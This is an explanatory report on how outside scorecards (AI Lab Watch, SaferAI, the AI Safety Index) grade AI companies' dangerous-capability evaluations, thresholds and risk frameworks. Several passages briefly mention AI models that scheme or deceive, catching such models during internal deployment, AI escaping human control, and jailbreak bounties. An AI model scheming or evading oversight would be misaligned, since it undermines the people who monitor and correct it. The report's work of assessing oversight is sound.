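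The scorecard covers internal deployment, when staff use a model that the public may not have, under its scheming criterion. Its demands here concern safeguards more than publication. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare for scheming especially during internal deployment and, if they can't reliably prevent it, to be ready to catch some of the models that scheme.

### How the 2025 version differs

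Stein-Perlman replaced the 2024 scorecard in May 2025. The old scorecard's categories included deployment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. One commenter complained that it gave companies twice as many points for having someone work on overseeing advanced AI as for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Red teaming is much easier for an outsider to verify. The same commenter thought the project focused too heavily on AI systems escaping human control and was too quirky to put social pressure on companies.

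Others noticed that the deployment criteria in effect penalised any company that released its weights, even if the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. In the 2025 version, the misuse category covers models offered through an API (an interface that lets customers use a model without holding its weights), and its criteria call for protection once models could enable catastrophic harm. In 2024, a commenter had also suggested a separate row for transparency, and the new version has a category for sharing information about risks.

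The complaint about focus still applies, since scheming has 21% of the weight in the new version and none of the seven categories covers everyday harms such as bias or privacy violations. Stein-Perlman is open about this focus, and says on the site that he worries powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The scores will probably be less useful to readers with other worries.

### The scores on evaluations alone

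The two categories closest to evaluation disclosure are risk assessment and information sharing. Combined at their relative weights of 27 to 8, they give Anthropic 42%, OpenAI 32%, Google DeepMind 25%, xAI 7%, Meta and Microsoft about 1% each, and DeepSeek zero. DeepMind is four points ahead of OpenAI overall but seven behind in these two categories, because its overall lead comes from safety research, planning and the prevention of scheming. The Stanford index shows the same reversal.

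Almost all of xAI's 7% score comes from information sharing. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman reported that the company had run no dangerous capability evaluations, although it said it planned to. The scorecard evidently gives credit for sharing other things, so a decent score for sharing doesn't mean a company has test results to share.

Stein-Perlman made a few more changes after July. On the version of the site with his September 2025 closing notice, he gives OpenAI 34% for risk assessment and raises Meta and xAI from 1% to 6%, leaving Anthropic and DeepMind unchanged. Scores for scheming, safety research and misuse also moved slightly. If the weights stayed the same, these changes together would shift no company's overall score by more than about 1.5 points.

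### Do the results support the companies' claims?

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman also launched a test version of a companion site, AI Safety Claims, to examine companies' dangerous capability evaluations one by one. He covered the latest model cards from four companies and, for Anthropic, the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than the newly released Claude 4. The June analysis on AI Lab Watch added Claude 4 and focused on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

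OpenAI's report on o3 contains a good example of the unexplained conclusions he objected to. The company gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. On the other three, the model matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It did not explain how it reached that view or what result would have changed it.

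DeepMind published even less evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published results from six multiple-choice tests in chemistry and biology, with no human scores for comparison. Its case for safety apparently rested on open-ended testing, in which the model did not consistently get people through the main bottlenecks, but DeepMind shared no details of that testing.

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below its thresholds of concern. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd. He also pointed out that Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

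The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models solved too few professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find, to be worrying. But Deep Research, its research agent, had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI never said what percentage would have been worrying. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had passed two, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4 passed all three. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, but DeepMind didn't publish a threshold either.

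Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation. Anthropic tested two models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier got 0.51 from that previous version on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap Anthropic reported between the two models. Anthropic attributed the difference from METR's score to its internal infrastructure and said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but admitted that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't looked into it.

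The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a developer could probably improve such a model easily, but later allowed only one on AI research tasks. DeepMind first reported a result of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

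The clearest case is Meta, which concluded from low scores on its own CyberSecEval 2 tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity in their present state. Other researchers then let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous, but he argued that Meta's tests could not have shown whether it was. When Meta published the next version, it mentioned the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

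These examples show that poor elicitation can be serious enough to overturn a result, but not how common it is. Stein-Perlman calls them cherry-picked and says public information is too thin for a systematic analysis.

### Replies and objections

The comments on the posts include some disagreement but no formal response from any of the companies. Stein-Perlman says that someone at Anthropic disagreed with him about whether a single attempt was reasonable on a programming test, and that he couldn't yet explain that person's argument well.

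A commenter on the AI Lab Watch analysis offered a more general defence, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, though real work often does. On this view, high scores exaggerate how useful a model would be to an attacker, so it makes sense to set very high thresholds. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices suggests that this argument has some merit, and OpenAI may well have been right about o3.

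But the defence doesn't justify the reports, because if test scores are such weak evidence of real danger, a company needs other evidence to conclude that a model is safe, and it should publish that evidence. The commenter also couldn't see why, on this reasoning, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. Stein-Perlman claimed only that the published results didn't support the conclusions, which would be true even if every conclusion were correct.

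By late August 2025 the companies had changed their position. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their earlier claims may still have been right when they made them, because the models had since improved. But outsiders now needed to check the companies' safeguards, which were filters to block harmful answers and security to stop extremists from stealing the weights. Evaluations of a model's abilities can't establish that either works.

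### How much depends on one person

The order of the top three labs depends little on the category weights. With all seven categories weighted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, which leaves the order unchanged. Anthropic beats OpenAI in every category, so no choice of weights could put OpenAI first. DeepMind beats Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, but those three categories would need about 73% of the total weight, rather than the 39% they have, to put DeepMind ahead.

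The scores on individual criteria are a bigger worry, because Stein-Perlman makes finer judgements than the Stanford team's two scorers and makes them alone. There is therefore no figure for how often another informed person would disagree with him. He also depends on public information. In 2024 a commenter said that Google had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective criteria that would capture it from public information.

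However, a single reader who follows the companies closely can notice things that a checklist would miss. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, a valid way to rule out danger because models now did so well on it. In the report on Claude 4, it said only that its models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier statement. Both reports would pass a checklist item on whether the company had published results.

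Readers can also check this kind of criticism themselves, because Stein-Perlman quotes the reports and explains his reasoning. This makes his written analysis more trustworthy than his percentages. A more formal method also gives it some support. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares recent model reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, and likewise calls for more transparency where reporting is still limited.

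### Maintenance stopped in September 2025

The most obvious weakness of a one-person scorecard is that the person may stop maintaining it. At the launch in 2024, Stein-Perlman was spending most of his time on the project and looking for an institution to take it on. He said he would continue or mostly drop it depending on feedback. According to a notice on the site, which gives no reason, he stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and may return or hand it over to someone else.

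He had expressed doubts about the value of such work a few months earlier. Commenting on his June analysis, he wrote that he didn't expect evaluation results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice, and didn't really see them helping governments either. He had made AI Safety Claims because companies were doing and interpreting evaluations badly and nobody else had written it up. Connecting these doubts with his decision to stop would be a guess.

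His newsletter stopped at the same time. The *AI Lab Watch* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, dated the last issue to September 2025 and listed nothing newer nine months later. The project has therefore stopped, though its author has left open the possibility of reviving it.

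## Rating the safety framework behind the evaluations: SaferAI

Stein-Perlman's most common complaint was that companies published test results without saying what result would have worried them. A company can specify this in its safety framework before it tests anything, and SaferAI grades companies on whether they do. It gives credit for written commitments to test often and hard enough, to act when a result crosses a stated threshold, and to publish the findings, but not for the tests themselves.

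### From a policy document to a percentage

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, drew on everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored only the frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did once. For example, a 2022 Anthropic paper described open-ended attempts to find new dangers, but an outsider can't tell from the paper whether Anthropic still makes such attempts. Large companies also publish more, which could bias the scores in their favour, and system cards vary in detail even within one company.

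The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers which dangers a company considers, how it looks for unknown ones, and whether it works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria) covers how much risk the company will accept, which risk thresholds follow from that, and whether it will stop if its safeguards fall short.
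- Risk treatment (21 criteria) covers the safeguards themselves and the continued testing of both models and safeguards.
- Risk governance (20 criteria) covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the process.

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total, so a criterion in risk identification counts on average more than twice as much as one in risk treatment.

A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means that it doesn't mention the matter at all, 25% that it gives limited information, and 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". SaferAI then takes weighted averages, level by level. Anthropic's five scores for how it tests models for dangerous capabilities combine like this:

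0.30 × 75 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 64

This 64% counts toward Anthropic's 41% for risk treatment. The company's overall score of 34% is the average of that 41% and its scores in the other three dimensions, which are 26%, 21% and 49%.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. SaferAI gives no figure for how often they disagreed, but it publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can find mistakes. For example, SaferAI gave Amazon 25% on coverage of known risks, partly for leaving out nuclear and radiological dangers, although Amazon's framework has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Raising that score to 50% would add about 1.3 points to Amazon's total of 18%.

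### The criteria that concern evaluations

Nine of the 65 criteria directly concern what a company will test and what it will tell others about the results. The table paraphrases what a framework must contain for full credit. The shares of the total come from multiplying SaferAI's weights together.

| Criterion | What the framework must contain | Share of total score | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below (of 12) |
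|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in words | For each risk, a precise danger sign that the company can measure before deployment, matched to the tests it runs | 2.2% | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | 3 |
| Thresholds in numbers | The same, with a number; some credit for a measurable test with no number yet | 2.2% | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) | 8 |
| Elicitation | Reasons to think that testers will bring out as much ability as a likely attacker could, with details such as the computing power used for extra training | 1.5% | 90% (OpenAI) | 5 |
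| Frequency | Repeat tests at intervals set both by time and by growth in the computing power used for training, with reasons | 1.3% | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 |
| Later improvements | How the tests allow for abilities that better tools or further training may add, or how large a safety margin the company leaves for them | 0.8% | 50% (Anthropic, Microsoft) | 7 |
| Outside vetting | Independent experts who review the test methods, and how the company chooses them | 0.8% | 25% (G42, Magic) | 10 |
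| Outside replication | Independent parties who repeat the company's tests or run them in its place | 0.8% | 50% (Anthropic) | 9 |
| Sharing results | Publication of all assessments against the thresholds, and prompt notice to the authorities when a model crosses one | 1.1% | 90% (Anthropic) | 2 |
| Non-interference | A promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently | 0.2% | 0% | 12 |

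SaferAI sets a demanding standard for elicitation. To meet it, a company might, for example, test a version of its model that never refuses or train the model further on the dangerous task, because someone who stole the weights could do the same. OpenAI describes several such methods and scores 90%, while five companies, including xAI and NVIDIA, score 0%.

Repeat testing matters because people find better ways to use a model after its release. Anthropic is the only company whose testing schedule depends on both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promises new tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and SaferAI gives it 90% for this. OpenAI scores zero for repeat testing, despite its high mark for elicitation.

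No company promises to let outside testers write up their findings independently. Such a promise may be the most valuable one in the table for a reader who relies on reports like SecureBio's, but a company that made it in full would gain only 0.2 points overall. Outside vetting of test methods is almost as rare and is also worth less than a point.

### One criterion on one company

Amazon's framework shows how SaferAI scores frameworks on numerical thresholds. Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Its threshold for cyberattacks also uses the phrase "material uplift". The framework describes human uplift trials, which give Amazon a way to measure that uplift.

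Amazon doesn't state how much uplift is material. If its trial found that novices succeed 10% more often with the model, or three times as often, Amazon could call either result material or immaterial. SaferAI therefore gives Amazon 25%, which includes credit for making the threshold measurable.

SaferAI recommends stating a number to improve the score. Amazon could write, for instance, that a model crosses the threshold if novices who use it complete a set laboratory task at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine (the factor of two is illustrative). If equally clear numbers for its other risks raised the score to 75%, Amazon's total would rise by 1.1 points.

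An outsider could then compare the published result with the published threshold. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether the threshold is a good one, and that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything.

### The scores

The last column below is a separate score for the nine evaluation criteria, calculated from SaferAI's scores and weights.

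| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Nine evaluation criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 38% |
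| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 8% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart overall but 15 points apart on evaluations, mostly because OpenAI doesn't commit to a testing schedule. Microsoft is joint sixth overall but third on evaluations. As with the Stanford index, a company's overall score is a poor guide to what it promises about its tests.

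The low totals don't mean that SaferAI is asking for things no company would agree to. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, apparently because the calculation there used OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis where it should have used the combined best of 39%.)

On some criteria, no company sets a good example. No company states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. None scores above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and nine score zero. None scores above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

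### Changes in the frameworks and changes in the grading

SaferAI has published three rounds of scores, but they can't be read as a trend. It graded the first round out of 5, and its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* said every company was far from the 4 that would have meant strong risk management. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI came last in that round. xAI is now eighth of twelve, but SaferAI has since added companies, changed the scale and stopped counting anything outside the frameworks.

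The second round came out in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes 65 criteria scored from 0 to 100%, as in the December round. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives July scores for five companies. Its criteria are numbered and weighted so much like SaferAI's that the scores almost certainly come from that round. These scores allow a rough comparison in one dimension.

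| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, December 2025 | Revision reported by SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | No |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | Yes |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | No |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | Yes |

Stelling and colleagues mention only two companies that revised their frameworks during the analysis, xAI and Google DeepMind, so those companies' gains may be real. But Meta lost ten points and OpenAI gained five, apparently without revising their frameworks. OpenAI's score for justifying which risks it leaves out rose from 10% to 50%. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed over time, but it evidently changed some criteria or read the same text differently. For example, the July list has at least four criteria for the search for unknown risks, while the December list has two.

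A ten-point change in one dimension moves the overall score by 2.5 points. That is more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind, so their relative order deserves little weight.

The wording of the frameworks is better evidence of change, and several companies have loosened it. Google DeepMind's first framework set an interval for repeating its evaluations, but the current one promises only "regular" evaluations, which SaferAI scores at 10%. An earlier version also gave a numerical example for its threshold on automated AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the current version refers only to historical rates. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it had dropped that commitment by August. Its draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the cyberattack thresholds, and the final framework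 in August no longer contained them.

Companies may have good reasons for such changes, but neither of these two explained them. Anthropic did give lengthy reasons in February 2026, when it replaced its framework and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but SaferAI's scores are still based on the older version. The Future of Life Institute graded newer frameworks in July 2026 under SaferAI's four headings, from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. These are letter grades from a panel, so they can't be used to update SaferAI's percentage scores.

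### Borrowing standards from aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI takes its criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. In those industries, a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then picks measurable signs that the risk is growing and sets a minimum standard for its safeguards at each level. An example of an acceptable risk in SaferAI's glossary is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

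There is a good argument for asking AI companies to do the same. A company that releases a dangerous model with certain safeguards has accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written that level down. Writing it down lets outsiders object to it and notice if the company later accepts more. SaferAI adds that AI companies may not be able to learn from accidents, as airlines did, because some of the possible harms are irreversible.

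But that last point also counts against the transfer. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail because thousands of similar pumps have failed. Nobody has a comparable record of epidemics started with a chatbot's help, so a company that put the yearly chance at 1% would largely be guessing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and a poor fit between emerging safety practices and established risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with international standards to find lessons for each.

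The objection is a good one for the five criteria that explicitly require numbers, but it explains little of the low scores. These criteria carry about 8.6% of the weight. Without them, Anthropic's score would rise only from 34% to about 37%, and Microsoft's from 18% to about 20%.

Most of what companies lack requires no new science. Eight of the twelve score zero for having an executive in charge of risk management, and seven score zero for internal audit. A company doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to let independent experts review its test methods. SaferAI draws a similar distinction. A company that copied the industry's best governance commitments would score 75%, while one that copied the best commitments on risk analysis would score only 39%, which suggests that the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. It is less certain whether governance rules from banks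 and power stations would make AI development safer, and the scores don't measure that.

Companies also have a reason to avoid firm wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. California's SB-53 may add to this reluctance. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a framework that uses "may" throughout contains very few commitments to violate. SaferAI accepts that loose wording can suit a document meant for internal learning, but objects that outsiders can't hold a company to such a document.

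### A promise to test is not a test

xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI mentions this among the limitations of its approach, since its scores take each document at face value. The opposite error is also possible, because a company with careful internal practices and a thin framework gets a low score.

Microsoft may be an example of the first error. It earns 75% each for its commitments on elicitation, how often it will repeat its tests, and sharing the results. AI Lab Watch, which grades practice, gave Microsoft 1% for risk assessment. Microsoft may have had few models powerful enough for its framework to apply, but a reader who saw only its framework score would still expect far more published testing than Stein-Perlman found. Similarly, OpenAI earns 90% for elicitation, but Stein-Perlman complains that its actual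 tests elicited too little.

There is broader evidence that companies don't reliably keep voluntary promises. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies kept earlier commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers also described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

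SaferAI helped G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which complicates G42's score. SaferAI discloses this, and G42 came third with only 24%. But because SaferAI grades only the written policy, a company that drafts its policy with SaferAI's help has an obvious advantage. G42 also scored 90% for promising annual external audits, which doesn't measure whether any audit has taken place.

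## Grading by expert panel: the AI Safety Index

Unlike SaferAI, which grades only what a company has written in its safety framework, the AI Safety Index also grades what the company has done. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. Like Stein-Perlman, the experts can catch problems that a checklist misses, such as an important danger missing from a company's list of those it tested for. However, readers see the evidence and the final grade but little of the reasoning that connects them.

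### From 37 indicators to a letter

The Summer 2026 edition sorts its 37 indicators into six domains: Risk Assessment (6), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4), and Information Sharing (10). Under each indicator, the staff set out facts about each company for the reviewers to read, usually with page references to the company's own documents. Indicators carry no points, unlike the questions in the Stanford index.

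The staff chose nine companies, mainly by their standing on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and by whether they were still investing in frontier models. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the staff kept it for one more edition.

The AI Safety Index drew on public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. It also drew on a 35-question survey, sent to each company in April, about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblower protections and the terms on which outsiders test models. Five companies answered the survey.

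The seven reviewers received the evidence on 3 June. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. All are volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Reviewers graded only the domains in their own fields and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on the company's own tests.

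The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American college scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and zero for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten.

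Suppose five reviewers gave a company B, B-, C+, C+ and C for Risk Assessment. The domain score would be:

(3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 5 = 2.46

The institute would publish this as a C+. The grades in this example are invented because the institute keeps the real ones confidential. It publishes a number for the overall grade but only a letter for each domain.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall | Score |
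|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
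| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

### The Risk Assessment domain

Risk Assessment is the domain most relevant to evaluation reporting. It covers how companies have tested their current flagship models, not their promises, which fall under the Safety Frameworks domain. The table below paraphrases the six Risk Assessment indicators and summarises what the staff found.

| Indicator | What it asks | What the staff found |
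|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Whether the company tests a model before release for abilities such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception | Detailed tests from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, thinner ones from xAI, almost nothing from the other four |
| Elicitation | How clearly the company explains its methods for bringing out a model's full ability | Several methods from the same four companies, one from xAI, none from the rest |
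| Human uplift trials | Whether the company runs controlled experiments on people with and without the model's help | None for any graded model |
| Independent review | Whether outside experts check the company's own evaluations and its reading of the results | None for any company |
| External testing before release | Whether outsiders test the model, with how much access and independence | Tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
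| Bug bounties | Whether the company rewards outsiders who find ways to make the model misbehave | Programmes covering model behaviour at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; narrower ones at Meta and xAI |

The elicitation indicator explicitly grades disclosure, and the Stanford index has no question about elicitation. The other indicators grade companies' practices, which reviewers can see only through what companies publish or tell the institute.

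The models are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. Anthropic had a more capable model than Opus 4.7 at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given to a few trusted organisations in April. Anthropic's C+ therefore mainly reflects its testing of the less dangerous of the two models.

Reviewers also received a short grading scale. A B requires robust assessments, good elicitation and at least limited external review. A C means partial assessments with little outside input, a D means fragmented ones with no external review, and an F means no credible assessment. Each grade also includes a condition about harm, and an A requires "no serious harm potential". A company that tested its model very well and found it dangerous would apparently not get an A, so the scale doesn't purely measure the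 quality of testing.

### What the panel saw on biological risk

The grading sheets show how differently four companies reported on the same danger.

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for biological and chemical capability, below Critical, because the model stayed under preset numerical thresholds on the tests of laboratory and design work most relevant to Critical. It did beat the baselines on some knowledge tests. The system card lists seven kinds of internal test, often with their size and comparison group. One has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, with a baseline from 12 people with doctorates. Another has 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model. All of this comes from eight pages of the system card.

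Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below both its threshold for help with such weapons and an earlier alert level. It found that the model gives accurate and usable information, but its instructions are not novel or complete enough at the critical stages to significantly help an attacker with few or moderate resources. The evidence included multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions, expert scenarios for each stage of an attack, and outside testing. The staff cite only one page of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and took most of these details from a longer report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer card refers readers there.

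xAI's two-page account of its Grok 4.1 evaluations gave results for tests on general biological knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning and chemistry. xAI compared the results with human baselines and other models, and said they were broadly similar to Grok 4's. But the model card didn't assign Grok 4.1 a level of risk, so readers can't tell what xAI concluded from the scores.

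DeepSeek's entry for V4 consists of the words "Not Mentioned".

The panel gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for the domain, xAI a D- and DeepSeek an F. This order is easy to defend on the biological evidence alone. OpenAI's account lets an outsider follow how its tests led to its decision. Google DeepMind's does too, but with less detail about the graded model itself. xAI reports scores but no decision, and DeepSeek reports neither.

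However, the OpenAI and Google entries describe the tests without giving the models' scores. For example, the sheet gives the score of an expert at the 80th percentile on OpenAI's protocol questions (36.4%), but a reviewer would have to open the system card for GPT-5.5's score. Reviewers had the links and, as specialists, may well have known the cards already. But anyone who relied on the sheet alone would have graded the range of tests and the stated reasoning more than the results.

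The staff also had to decide what counts as a risk evaluation. Z.ai reported that GLM 5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real software. The staff noted that this was unrelated to risk assessment, although they listed the same benchmark among Anthropic's cyber risk evaluations. A reasonable explanation is that Anthropic used its result to judge how dangerous Opus 4.7 was, while Z.ai offered its result as a sign of quality.

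### Grades for testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for Risk Assessment. The institute reports that OpenAI came first, and two reviewers singled it out for covering the widest range of risks. Readers can't tell from the published letter grades exactly how large its lead was, but if a C+ means a score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, the three companies are less than 0.4 points apart.

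Meta's D+ is harder to explain. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark that does not refuse requests, described in some detail how it elicited the model's capabilities, and concluded that without safeguards the model would reach the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It named eight outside organisations that had worked on the model, including SecureBio and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. On several indicators, Meta's entry is at least as full as Google's. In its summary, the institute faults Meta for omitting evaluations of manipulation, a model's ability to change people's beliefs by harmful means. But OpenAI came first, and the grading sheet shows no such evaluation for it either.

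The institute doesn't publish the reasons for the difference, and without weights or individual grades, an outsider can't work out which indicator lowered Meta's grade by a full letter. The lower grade may be justified if Meta's tests were weaker than they look in outline, or if reviewers discounted a first serious effort from a company with a poor record.

One published comment on Meta is also doubtful. The institute credits the company with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the institute's own grading sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. By contrast, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards), and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards.

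xAI received a D-. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of any data on automated AI research. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai received an F because they offered almost nothing to assess.

Mistral, which ranked last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, as do the three Chinese companies in the bottom half of the ranking. Some indicators fit such companies badly. For instance, giving outside testers access before release matters less if anyone can run the model afterwards. But the case for testing dangerous capabilities before release is stronger for open models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

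The Chinese companies might have a fairer complaint, since they answer to regulators more than to readers of system cards. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for this reason. But the summary gives the companies little excuse in this domain, because China has no binding national rules on assessing frontier risks, and the most relevant document on testing for dangerous capabilities is a draft standard from Shanghai.

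### Uplift trials, outside testers and internal use

The panel identified three practices that almost every company lacks, including those at the top.

The Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran a human uplift trial on its graded model, yet the sheet on Google's biological evaluations lists preliminary results from a wet-lab trial by Panoplia Laboratories. Both statements are correct, because the trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model being graded. The trial compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Google cited the results in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, and the institute's staff carried them over to the entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

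Anthropic ran a controlled trial on Opus 4.6, and another in which people with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but for Opus 4.7 it relied on expert red teaming, automated tasks and knowledge tests. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since the GPT-5 system card.

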